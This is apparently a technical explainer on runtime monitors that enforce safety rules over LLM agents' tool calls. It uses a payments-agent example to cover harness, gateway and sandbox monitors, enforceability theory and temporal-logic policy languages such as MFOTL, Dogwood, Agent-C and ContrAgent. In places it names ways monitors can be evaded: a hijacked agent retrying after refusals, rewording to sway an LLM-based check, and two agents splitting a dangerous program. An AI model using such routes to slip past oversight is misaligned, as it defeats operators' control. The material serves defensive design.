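The simplest place to put the monitor is the harness, which already runs the tools. Sapien works this way, and adding it to an agent mostly means calling its three functions at the right moments. The monitor can check every call the harness runs, whether the tool is local or remote, and can use the user's original request. But each agent's developers have to add the monitor themselves, and a bug in the harness could make it skip the check. The monitor also treats a script as a single call, however many things it does. Before testing Sapien on the benchmark of long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues blocked a tool that could run any Python code.

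A company with many agents may prefer a *gateway*, a separate service that the agents' tool calls pass through. *guardscope* (2026) distinguishes gateways that intercept traffic between the harness and its tools from cloud services that enforce the policy inside the provider's systems. Microsoft offers both.

AWS's gateway can handle calls to tools, other agents and language models, so a single rule can draw on all three. Because the monitor is outside the agent's code, a bug in that code can't change the rules or the state. But the gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, so it would miss an agent editing a file on its own machine. If a request passes through the company's other systems, they have to forward an identity token for AWS to link the agent's actions to the session.

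AWS also hides the policy from the agent, while Sapien shows the agent the policy to help it plan. Security shouldn't depend on hiding the policy, and Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker knows all of it.

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. Sandboxes suit coding agents, which spend much of their time running commands and scripts. In AWS's Strands Box, shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each go through their own checkpoint, and the four checkpoints share one event history. According to Help Net Security, a rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether the agent read it with a shell command or a Python script.

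Strands Box has gaps too. If a user gives the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access, and the agent's reads and writes don't appear in the event history. The checkpoints also contain complex code, and Brooker acknowledges that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

Tether runs each command in a sandbox and checks its effects before making them permanent. The sandbox puts a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back outgoing network traffic. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether saves the file changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

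In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server list over the report, and then runs the first upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and the copy. The copy makes the report sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload.

This method can't undo changes outside the sandbox. For the payments agent, a trial run of `transfer_funds` would either move real money or not show whether the bank would accept the transfer. The monitor has to decide from the arguments and the state before the request is sent, either in the harness or at a gateway.

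## Which rules can be enforced by stopping, and what stopping costs

In the six-call session, the monitor could see only the session so far, and it could respond to a bad call only by ending the session. That is enough to enforce the payments agent's three rules, but there are rules that no monitor of this kind can enforce. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*.

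### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. Rule 2 is an example, because once the agent has transferred $6,000, no later call can bring the total back under the cap. Rules 1 and 3 are safety properties too, because the agent can't unsend an email, and looking up an account after a transfer doesn't make the transfer legitimate.

A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually sends a receipt for every debit". Suppose the agent has paid a supplier $2,000 and hasn't yet emailed the receipt. It can still comply by sending the email, but if the monitor halts it now, the agent will never send the receipt and the rule will be broken. The monitor could have refused the transfer, but refusing such transfers would also block agents that would go on to send the receipt.

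Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, give exact definitions for finite sessions. Let *P*(σ) mean that session σ obeys the rule.

- **Safety:** if *P*(σ) is false, then *P*(σ′) is false for every session σ′ that begins with σ.
- **Liveness:** for every σ, there is some session σ′ that begins with σ and for which *P*(σ′) is true.

Many rules combine the two. Suppose the agent must send each receipt within ten calls of the transfer. After eight calls without a receipt, it can still comply, but once it misses the deadline, nothing can repair the violation. If sessions that end before the deadline don't count as violations, the rule is a pure safety property. A monitor can then enforce it by halting the session before the deadline passes, although the supplier still gets no receipt.

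Other rules can't be judged from a single session. An email leaks a confidential record if the agent would have written something different had the record been different, so the monitor would have to compare the session with others that never took place. Schneider observes that monitors meant to stop leaks enforce a stricter rule. Rule 1, for example, blocks all outside email after a confidential read, including email that reveals nothing.

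### The security automaton and the first bad prefix

Schneider describes a halting monitor as a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of possible events, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and event. If the function gives no next state, the monitor halts the program before the event happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, and Rule 1 has almost the same automaton:

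| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | `read_record` returns a confidential record | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else | Clean |
| Exposed | `send_email` to an outsider | None, so halt |
| Exposed | Anything else | Exposed |

For Rule 2, the automaton needs a state for every possible total, or 500,001 states if the company counts in cents. That is too many to draw, so Schneider also allows the state to be a set of variables. The result is much like the loop in the previous section, where `check` tests whether a transition exists and `update` takes it.

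Proving the limit requires a definition of enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues require that every session the monitor outputs obey the rule, and that the monitor leave unchanged any session that already obeys it. Without the second requirement, a monitor that blocked every call could enforce all three of the company's rules.

A simple monitor can enforce any safety property that a program can check. It keeps the whole trace and allows a call only if the trace would still obey the rule with that call added. The monitor never interferes with a session that obeys the rule, because later calls can't undo a violation, so every prefix of that session must obey the rule too. If a session would break the rule, the monitor halts it just before the first call that would do so.

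For the converse, suppose a rule has a bad prefix that later calls can repair, such as a transfer without a receipt. The monitor can't let a session reach this prefix, because the agent might stop there. But some good session begins with the same prefix, so the monitor has to halt that session too, which violates one of the two requirements. Only rules whose bad prefixes can't be repaired avoid this problem, and those rules are the safety properties.

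A company that wants receipts can still enforce a weaker rule. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except provide the service. Similarly, the company could require the payments agent's next call after a transfer to be the receipt. The monitor would block any other call, so at most one transfer per session could lack a receipt. It couldn't stop the agent from ending the session after the transfer.

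A monitor can also track a liveness property without enforcing it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies Schneider's approach to tool calls. Its monitor treats a required response as pending until it occurs, and blocks a call only if no continuation could satisfy the rule. If the session ends without the response, the rule has failed, which is useful to know in an audit but too late to prevent. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add liveness properties to Dogwood. Schneider's result implies that enforcing them will require more than denying calls.

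### Monitors that edit the session

Ligatti and colleagues also study monitors with more power. A suppression automaton can drop a single call and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add calls, and an *edit automaton* can do both.

An edit automaton that can hold calls back can enforce any property of individual sessions. It withholds calls until the sequence obeys the rule, then releases them together. In the paper's example, a shopper must pay for any apples taken. If the shopper pays first, the automaton withholds the payment until the shopper takes the apples, then releases both actions.

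Withholding calls works badly for an agent. To guarantee a receipt for every transfer, the monitor would have to withhold the transfer until the agent sent the receipt, but the agent waits for the bank's confirmation before it writes one. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that interactive programs usually need the result of each action before they can continue. They prove that if the monitor must forward every good call before it considers the next, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, unless something else already restricts which sessions can occur.

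Insertion is more promising when an extra call does no harm. In another of the paper's examples, cable car passengers must show a ticket, and a monitor can show it for anyone who boards without doing so, because showing it twice is harmless. Similarly, the harness could email a standard receipt after every transfer, as long as suppliers don't mind getting a second one from the agent. The guarantee would then come from the harness's code, and it would fail if the email server was down. The company would also have to exempt these receipts from Rule 1.

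### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties by stopping the program. Schneider's example is a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may wait for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this limit because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

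Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory in 2012. They divide events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can't. They then compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The monitor can't prevent the failure or slow the clock, but it can block logins, so the rule is enforceable.
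- After a request, a delivery must follow within three units of time. Here the clock itself completes the violation, so the rule is not enforceable.

They prove that, in general, a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, every session that breaks the rule must contain an event that the monitor can block, not just observe, after which no continuation could obey the rule. Second, a program must always be able to decide whether the session so far could still become one that obeys the rule. Third, a session with no events must obey the rule.

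An agent's monitor can usually observe a tool's result but not prevent it. By the time the monitor learns that a record is confidential, the tool has already read it. Rule 1 is still enforceable, because the monitor can block the email that completes the violation. The monitor can't enforce a rule against ever opening a confidential record in this way, because the request contains only a record number, which doesn't show whether the record is confidential. The harness could still prevent most of the harm by hiding the result from the model. Hiding a bank's confirmation of a transfer would not help, because the money has already moved.

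The two classes are a simplification. A monitor may be able to block a transfer but not reverse it, and to send its own email but not forge a bank's confirmation. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore arrange actions in a lattice, a partial ordering by how much control the monitor has over each.

### Halting, refusing and asking

At the first violation, a monitor can halt the session, refuse the call and let the session continue, or ask a person what to do.

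Suppose the monitor refuses call 5 of the six-call session, the third transfer of $2,000, and tells the agent that the transfer would exceed the cap. The state doesn't change, and the agent moves on to call 6, the email to an outsider, which in this case is the supplier's receipt for the first two payments. Rule 1 blocks the email because the record that the agent read in call 4 set the confidential flag. That flag never clears, so the agent can't send the receipt in this session.

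| | Halting | Refusing and continuing | Asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 5, the third transfer | Blocked, and the session ends | Blocked, and the agent gets the reason | Waits for an answer |
| Call 6, the email | Never reached | Blocked by Rule 1 | Needs a second answer |
| Most the agent can transfer | $4,000 | $5,000 | Whatever the person approves |
| Main cost | Unfinished work | Further attempts | Delay and tired reviewers |

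Halting prevents a hijacked agent from making more harmful calls, but it doesn't undo earlier ones and can leave work half done. Here the supplier has received $4,000 of the $6,000 that the agent meant to pay, and no receipt. Somebody has to work out from the trace what happened and finish the job.

A rule could require the agent to clean up before it continues, but such a rule can't always be enforced. In one of Basin and colleagues' examples, a system that suffers a failure must undo its actions in reverse order before doing anything else. A monitor that can't prevent failures can't enforce this rule, because a second failure may interrupt the undoing. Tool errors could also interrupt an agent's clean-up, and some actions, such as a bank transfer, may be impossible to undo.

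Refusing a call is better than halting the agent when the policy may be wrong. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a generated rule that requires the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database lists it as "London Luxury". Halting would end the task over this mismatch, whereas an agent told why its call was refused may find another way to finish. They also suggest that a refusal may return an agent to the user's task after it has followed an injected instruction.

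The drawback is that the agent can try again. After the monitor refuses call 5, the agent could transfer another $1,000 to A-17 and reach the cap exactly. For an honest agent that may be a sensible part-payment, but a hijacked agent can use the same opening to take everything the rules permit. Retrying can't defeat a correct rule about amounts or accounts, because the monitor checks every attempt the same way. But it gives an attacker more chances to find a gap in a badly written rule, and the explanations make such gaps easier to find. The risk is greater where the policy relies on a language model's judgement, because rewording an attempt may change the verdict.

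Refusing can also lead to a dead end. Suppose the company adds a rule that the next call after a transfer must be its receipt. The agent reads a confidential record and then makes a transfer that the policy allows. Rule 1 now blocks the receipt, and the new rule blocks everything else, so the session can only end. Schneider notes that some safety properties leave a program with no acceptable next step. A monitor that must always let the program continue can therefore enforce fewer rules than one that may halt it.

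Asking a person helps when the right answer depends on something outside the session, such as whether the finance director has agreed to a larger payment. It also changes the rule to "no more than $5,000 without approval", since the total rises to $6,000 if someone approves call 5. The monitor should check the call again once the answer arrives, because a price may be out of date or other transfers may have gone through by then.

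Tiffany and colleagues decided against sending blocked calls to the user, because this shifts enforcement onto a person, who may tire and approve requests without reading them. They accept a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions, even ones that the policy allows. Whether a large transfer needs confirmation depends on how easily the user could reverse it and how much risk the user will accept, and a policy generator can't infer either from the request.

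For the payments agent, refusing a blocked call is a reasonable default, because most blocked calls will probably be mistakes by the agent or the policy's author. The monitor could halt the session after several refusals, or immediately if the agent tries to pay an account that no lookup returned. It could then request human approval only for the few payments where a person's judgment would help.

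### Predicting an agent and checking it

Most of the theorems in Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) are about predicting what an agent will do, so they rule out less enforcement by stopping than they seem to. The paper describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a second, dangerous one. Predicting whether the dangerous program will ever run requires knowing whether the first will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Limits on memory and running time make prediction possible in principle, but the number of situations to check can grow exponentially with the length of the agent's context.

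A monitor doesn't need to predict whether the first program will finish, because it can wait until the agent requests the second and block that request. If the first program never finishes, the agent never makes the request.

This assumes that the monitor can recognise the dangerous program, and one of the theorems does apply to checks on individual requests. Franco and Gershenson call a guardrail *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks nothing else. They define a program as dangerous if it computes the same results as some known dangerous program on every input, and they prove that no guardrail can be both sound and complete under this definition. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets the definition. A rule against such programs therefore fails Basin and colleagues' second condition.

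The payments agent's rules don't depend on what an unknown program would compute, so a monitor can always decide whether a total exceeds $5,000 or an account is in a set. Franco and Gershenson themselves point out that a sound and complete guardrail exists when an algorithm can decide which requests belong to the forbidden class.

Their result becomes a practical problem when an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code. Putting the Python interpreter on a list of approved tools doesn't help, because the agent can still give it a dangerous program as input. A monitor that judges scripts by what they compute has to block some harmless ones or miss some harmful ones. It can avoid that judgement by checking a script's effects instead, as Tether does.

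Franco and Gershenson also show that two agents can split a dangerous program between them. One runs the first half and sends the result to the other, which runs the rest. If each agent has its own monitor, both halves can pass, even if either monitor would have detected the whole program. Rule 2 has the same weakness if the company runs two payments agents in separate sessions. Each can transfer $5,000, and neither monitor's total includes the other agent's transfers.

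## Rules written in temporal logic

A programmer could write the monitor's `check` and `update` functions by hand for the payments agent's three rules. With dozens of rules, this becomes error-prone, and an auditor would have to read the code to learn what the rules are. The programmer could instead write each rule as a formula in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what has happened, when, and in what order. A general-purpose program can then work out from the formula what to store and how to check each call.

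### Metric first-order temporal logic

*Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) is temporal because it describes the order of events, and metric because it can measure the time between them. It is first-order because it can refer to the values inside events, such as account numbers. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks MFOTL formulas against a sequence of timestamped steps. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) likens each step to a small database that a formula can query. For the payments agent, a step could contain any of these facts:

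- `returned(a)`: a lookup has returned account *a*.
- `transfer(a, m)`: the agent requests a transfer of *m* dollars to account *a*.
- `confidential()`: a tool has returned a confidential record.
- `outside_email()`: the agent requests an email to an outsider.

Let *t*(*i*) be the time of step *i*. The main operators then have these meanings:

- `ONCE[0,w] P` is true at step *i* if P is true at some step *j* ≤ *i* with *t*(*i*) − *t*(*j*) ≤ *w*.
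- `P SINCE[0,w] Q` is true at step *i* if Q is true at some step *j* ≤ *i* with *t*(*i*) − *t*(*j*) ≤ *w*, and P is true at every step after *j*, up to and including *i*.
- `FORALL a. P` is true if P is true for every value of *a*.

Without the brackets, `ONCE` and `SINCE` have no time limit.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives an example of a rule with a time limit. An agent may export data *o* only if somebody consented to it in the last 24 hours, a condition written as `ONCE[0,24] consent(o)`. If the consent comes at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passes, but the same export at hour 48 is a violation. After a new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes.

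The same paper uses `SINCE` for a building controller that may choose a setpoint above 28 only in maintenance mode. The condition is `NOT maint_off() SINCE maint_on()`, which means that maintenance mode came on at some point and nobody has turned it off since. `ONCE maint_on()` would be wrong because it stays true after maintenance ends.

Two of the payments agent's rules are now short formulas, which must hold at every step:

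```
Rule 1:  outside_email() → NOT ONCE confidential()
Rule 3:  FORALL a, m.  transfer(a, m) → ONCE returned(a)
```

In Rule 3, the variable *a* appears on both sides of the arrow, so the account in the transfer must be one that a lookup returned. A logic without variables would need a separate formula for every possible account number. If the timestamps are in minutes, replacing `ONCE` with `ONCE[0,60]` would limit the rule to lookups from the last hour.

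In practice, a monitor searches for violations. For Rule 3, it evaluates `transfer(a, m) AND NOT ONCE returned(a)` and gets a list of offending transfers, which should be empty. The `transfer(a, m)` condition keeps the search finite, because there are infinitely many account numbers that no lookup has returned, but only one transfer in the current step. To block a call instead of reporting it, the monitor adds the call to the trace provisionally, evaluates the formula, and removes the call if it finds a violation.

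MFOTL also has operators for the future, such as "within the next ten minutes". A monitor may have to wait until that period ends to evaluate them, so they are of little use for deciding whether a call may run now.

### Why Rule 2 needs a sum

The operators described so far can require that an event happened, but they can't add up the amounts in an unknown number of events. Without a sum, Rule 2 would need one case for two transfers that together exceed $5,000, another for three, and so on up to 500,001 transfers of one cent.

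Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, therefore extended MFOTL with operators modelled on those in SQL, the database query language. They include sums and averages, and a formula can group the results, so a company could also cap the total for each supplier. In a loose notation, a violation of Rule 2 is:

```
(SUM of m over all a, m, n
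   where ONCE (transfer(a, m) AND position(n))) > 5000
```

The rule needs the position *n* of each transfer in the trace to count repeated payments correctly. In the six-call session, the agent makes two transfers of $2,000 to A-17. Without *n*, `ONCE transfer(a, m)` returns a set that contains each distinct row only once, so both transfers become the single row (A-17, 2000). The sum would stay at $2,000 however often the agent repeated the payment. With *n* included, the third transfer brings the sum to $6,000 and the monitor blocks it.

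A hand-written monitor can enforce the same rules, but a formula lets people read the rule separately from the bookkeeping and reuse the program that checks it. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* cites an evaluation in which MFOTL queries were easier to maintain than the equivalent, much longer MySQL queries.

### Updating a formula one step at a time

The definition of `SINCE` refers to earlier steps, but the monitor doesn't have to search them again at each call. `P SINCE Q` is true now in either of two cases:

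1. Q is true now.
2. P is true now, and `P SINCE Q` was true one step earlier.

The monitor needs to store only the previous answer, one yes-or-no value. `ONCE Q` is the special case where P is always true. For `ONCE confidential()`, the value becomes "yes" at the first confidential record and never changes back. The hand-written monitor kept this same flag for Rule 1.

To handle a time limit, the monitor in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* stores one more number, the age of the latest usable Q at the previous step. This is the smallest window for which the formula would have been true at that step. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes and the stored age is 25 minutes. If the next step comes 30 minutes later, the age is 55 minutes and the formula can still be true. If it comes 45 minutes later, the age is 70 minutes and Q has expired.

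When the window extends to the present, the monitor can ignore older occurrences of Q because they expire sooner. For a rule such as "between 10 and 60 minutes ago", the latest Q may be too recent while an older one counts, so the monitor has to store several timestamps.

When a rule has variables, the monitor stores a table instead of a single value. For the one-hour version of Rule 3, the table lists each account with the time of its latest lookup, and the monitor can delete a row an hour after that time. Without the time limit, it has to keep every row until the session ends.

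*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives a general algorithm for formulas with nested operators and variables. The algorithm keeps auxiliary tables for the temporal parts of the formula and discards data that can't affect the current answer or any later one. The paper proves that, under an additional restriction, memory use grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the trace.

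### The Dogwood language

AWS released Dogwood, its extension of Cedar for session history, as open source in August 2026. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. According to InfoQ, its core is a subset of MFOTL, and the commonly used operators are shorthand for longer formulas in that core:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly` | A matching event happened within the window |
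| `count_within` | The number of matching events |
| `count_distinct_within` | The number of different values in those events |
| `sum_within` | A running total |

AWS's AgentCore platform, which runs Dogwood policies, also documents `since within`. For counts and sums, its examples use the longer core notation.

An author puts the history condition in a block marked `when temporal`. With AWS's long resource names left out, Rule 3 looks like this:

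```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"lookup_account"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.account: context.input.destination
  }
};
```

`formerly within 24h` corresponds to `ONCE` with a 24-hour window, the longest that AgentCore allows. `response` selects successful results, not requests or errors. The last condition requires the destination in the current request to equal the account that the lookup returned. The MFOTL formula expresses this requirement with the shared variable *a*.

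Rule 2 uses the core notation:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum m for (m: Long), (n: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h (Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
         eventResource: resource, input.amount: m } && tp(n))))
    == spent && spent > 5000
};
```

The term `tp(n)` gives the position that distinguishes equal transfers. AWS's example forbids a transfer when the total is *at least* $3,000, so it blocks the third of three $1,000 transfers. Rule 2 allows a total of exactly $5,000, so its comparison must be `>`.

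Rule 1 combines a check of the session history with an ordinary Cedar condition. Its `forbid` blocks an email if the temporal block finds a confidential record there, and its `unless` block exempts recipients on the company's domain.

AgentCore limits each policy to three temporal operators and each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, so a long rule may have to be split into several policies. Dogwood measures its time windows back from the current call. A cap that resets at midnight needs a window tied to the calendar, which InfoQ lists among AWS's plans.

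#### From a condition on history to a Cedar decision

Cedar itself never reads the history. When the payments agent requests a transfer to A-17, the system reaches its decision as follows:

1. It includes the new request in the session's history for the evaluation.
2. It searches that history for a lookup response in the last 24 hours whose account is A-17.
3. It writes the answer, true or false, into a field of the request's context.
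4. Cedar reads the field like any other attribute and applies the `permit` if the value is true.

This design lets Dogwood reuse Cedar's rules for combining permits and forbids, but Cedar's analysis tools don't support the temporal conditions. Suppose one rule permits a transfer if a lookup returned the account in the last hour, and another forbids it if a lookup returned the account in the last two hours. The permit can never take effect, because any lookup from the last hour also falls in the last two. Cedar's analyser finds this kind of mistake in rules that compare refund amounts, but not in rules that check the session history.

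According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Losing the analysis is significant because AWS chose Cedar partly for it, arguing that policies need to be easier for a company to reason about than an agent's behaviour. A company that uses Dogwood can keep its stateless rules in plain Cedar, where the analysis still works, but it has to find mistakes in its temporal rules by testing. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records what a policy would decide without enforcing it.

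#### One-time approvals and cool-downs

Suppose the company gives the payments agent an approval tool and wants each approval to cover one transfer. Following AWS's pattern, the transfer needs a permit with this condition:

```
!Action::"transfer_funds"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h
Action::"approve_payment"::response{ eventResource: resource }
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition is true if an approval came through in the last hour and no transfer has finished since.

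| Minute | Event | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transfer request | False: no approval yet | Denied |
| 1 | Approval response | True | |
| 2 | Transfer request | True: no transfer has finished since the approval | Allowed |
| 3 | Transfer response | False: the transfer has used the approval | |
| 4 | Transfer request | False | Denied |
| 5 | Approval response | True | |
| 6 | Transfer request | True | Allowed |

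The update rule for `SINCE` gives the same answers. At minute 4, no transfer is finishing, so the left side is true. But the whole condition was false at minute 3 and no new approval has arrived, so it stays false.

If the rule had `request` instead of `response` on the left, the agent could never make a transfer. At minute 2, the current event is a transfer request, so "no transfer request since the approval" is false. A new approval wouldn't help, because the next request would cancel it too.

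AWS's pattern has two gaps that a payments company would want to close. An approval to pay one supplier $10 would also cover a $5,000 payment to another. And a `response` means only that the approval tool ran successfully, so a manager's "no" could count as an approval. In a separate example about share sales, AWS matches the stock and the number of shares, and requires the tool's output to contain `approved: true`. The company could likewise match the account and the amount, and require the same output. Two transfers requested at the same moment could still share one approval, because neither has finished when the monitor checks the other.

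The cool-down rule forbids a transfer if another one finished in the last minute:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1m
    Action::"transfer_funds"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

If a transfer finishes at 10:00:00, the monitor denies a request at 10:00:30 and allows one at 10:01:30. If the rule used `request` instead of `response`, every request would match itself, because the definition of `ONCE` allows *j* = *i*.

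AgentCore's `count` tallies events, not distinct people, so two approvals from the same manager would satisfy a rule that requires two approvals.

### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

Dogwood checks a finished tool call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which can intervene while the model is still generating the call. Its policy language has five basic predicates:

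| Predicate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `Forall` | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
| `Exists` | At least one call to a tool meets a condition |
| `Before` | Each call to one tool has a matching earlier call to another |
| `After` | Each call to one tool has a matching later call to another |
| `Seq` | Two calls both happen, in a given order |

Rule 3 is a `Before` rule:

```
Before(transfer_funds(destination = d), True,
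       f: lookup_account(name = .*), output(f) == d)
```

The first part names the call that the rule restricts, and `True` means the rule applies to every such call. The rest requires that an earlier lookup, for any name, returned account *d*. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic with explicit times: for every time *t* at which the agent calls `transfer_funds`, there is an earlier time *t′* at which it called `lookup_account` and got the same account.

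A rule can also read a tool's data directly, through functions that the tool's developer supplies. In one of the paper's examples, a shop's agent may open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The trace may not show who owns the order, because the agent hasn't opened it yet. Agent-C gets the owner with `state(order_belongs_to(order_id))` and compares it with the customer ID from the earlier lookup. This assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime, which may not be true of a busy order database.

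For each step of the session, Agent-C does the following:

1. The model generates a tool name and then the arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C reads any tool data that the rules need and adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
3. It translates the trace into a formula and passes it, together with the policy, to Z3. This is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.
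4. If some continuation of the trace could satisfy the policy, the tool runs.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the text of the call, back to the tool name, and has the model generate another one.
6. If the model reaches the retry limit without producing a compliant call, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation.

Step 4 tests for a possible continuation because a later call can still satisfy an `After` rule, such as one that requires a receipt for every transfer. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks the policy again and marks the ending as an error if a receipt is missing.

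Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the policy, it still complies after Agent-C approves a call. A trace complies in this sense if it has a continuation that satisfies the policy, whether or not the agent chooses it. Their proof about whole sessions covers only those that pass the check at the end. Agent-C therefore stays within Schneider's limit. It can block a transfer that wasn't preceded by a lookup, but it can't make the agent send a receipt.

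Going back to an earlier point in the generated text requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers usually don't expose in full. For their models, Agent-C instead requests a new response to the whole prompt after each failed check. This uses more tokens but gives the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't depend on token-level control, although Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C as relying on it.

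Agent-C's steps have an order but no clock times, so its language can't express time windows. The language also can't express a sum over past calls, so for Rule 2 a developer would have to supply the total through a function that reads the tool's data.

Chaining `Before` rules can also forbid too much. Suppose a transfer needs an approval, and that approval needs an earlier lookup. Two `Before` rules enforce this, but they also forbid any approval without an earlier lookup, even in a session with no transfers. AWS's example of a chain of steps, which uses one permit for each link, has the same side effect. MFOTL avoids it by nesting operators: `transfer → ONCE (approval AND ONCE lookup)`.

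### Contracts between an agent and its environment

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, expresses each rule as a *contract*, which pairs an *assumption* about the agent's environment with a *guarantee* about the agent. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a problem with the environment rather than with the agent.

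Both parts use linear temporal logic on finite traces, whose operators `NEXT`, `EVENTUALLY`, `ALWAYS` and `UNTIL` describe the rest of the session. Before each step, ordinary code runs true-or-false tests, such as "this is a refund" or "the amount is at most $42", on the call and the session's counters. The formulas use only the results of these tests and have no variables for account numbers or amounts.

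Take a guarantee that requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits each refund to $42:

```
(NOT refund UNTIL approval) AND ALWAYS (refund → amount ≤ 42)
```

After each call, ContrAgent rewrites the formula into what the rest of the session still has to satisfy.

| Call | Requirement on the rest of the session |
|---|---|
| Start | The whole formula |
| Approval | `ALWAYS (refund → amount ≤ 42)` |
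| Refund of $30 | No change |
| Refund of $50 | False, so ContrAgent blocks the call |

The approval satisfies the first half of the formula, leaving only the second half. The $50 refund would make that half false, whatever the agent does later, so ContrAgent blocks the refund, removes it from the monitored trace, and reports to the agent which contract it would have broken. Like the stored value for `SINCE`, the rewritten formula replaces the history, so the computation needed for a check doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

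`UNTIL` requires the approval to happen eventually, so a session with no refunds and no approval fails at the end. Xiao and colleagues avoid this in a similar rule by adding "or there is never a refund".

Contracts can also specify what an agent must do next. If the company requires a receipt immediately after each transfer, the guarantee is `ALWAYS (transfer → NEXT receipt)`. After accepting a transfer, ContrAgent tells the agent that the next call must be the receipt and rejects anything else. If the guarantee uses `EVENTUALLY` instead of `NEXT`, ContrAgent lets the agent continue, reminds it of any missing receipts when the session is about to end, and records a failure if they don't arrive.

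ContrAgent also analyses the contracts in advance, which Dogwood can't do for temporal rules. It tests whether all the contracts can apply and be satisfied in the same session, and if not, it looks for the smallest conflicting groups. This test catches direct contradictions but can miss combinations of rules that can leave the agent stuck. Rule 1 and a rule that requires a receipt after each transfer are one such combination, but they pass the test because many sessions satisfy both.

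ContrAgent may detect later than Agent-C would that a session can no longer satisfy a rule. It reports a permanent violation only when the rewritten formula simplifies to "false", which can happen some steps after satisfying the rule has become impossible. At every call, Agent-C's solver searches for a continuation that satisfies the rule, which takes more computation.

### Fitting the language to the rule

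The table compares how the four languages handle some requirements that the payments company might have.

| Requirement | MFOTL | Dogwood in AgentCore | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the sum of transfers | Yes | Yes | Only through a function that reads the total | Needs a new counter |
| Transfer only to an account from any earlier lookup | Yes | Yes, within 24 hours | Yes | Built-in test compares with one stored value |
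| Lookup no more than an hour old | Yes | Yes | No | Through a timer outside the formal model |
| Receipt at some point after a transfer | Only with a deadline | No | Yes, checked at the end | Yes, with a reminder |
| Current data from a tool's database | If the trace includes it | If the request includes it | Yes | If the session's context includes it |

MFOTL is the most flexible for rules about past events, because rules can nest its operators and use the same variable throughout a formula. Dogwood combines such rules with Cedar's checks on the caller's identity, and it can treat a denied call as a separate event. Agent-C differs from the others in having direct access to a tool's data, which suits a rule such as "refund only to the original payment method". Only ContrAgent separates the environment's failures from the agent's.

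Dogwood covers all three of the payments agent's rules, as long as sessions last no more than 24 hours. It can also enforce part of the receipt requirement if the company rewrites it as a rule about the past. A `forbid` on `transfer_funds` with the condition "no email has gone out since the last transfer" would stop the agent from making another transfer until it had sent an email, but the last transfer of a session could still go without one.

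## Rules written as permitted sequences or as code with memory

A temporal formula restricts particular calls and allows all others. A policy in Sapien, the policy engine built at Google, instead describes the sequences of calls that could complete the user's task, and the monitor refuses any call that doesn't fit one of them. Tiffany and colleagues write these sequences as *regular expressions*, a notation programmers normally use for patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters.

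### Sapien's policy language

A policy combines calls with a few operators:

- `a . b` means a, then b.
- `a + b` means either a or b.
- `a*` means a any number of times, including none.
- `a || b` means both a and b, with their steps interleaved in any order.

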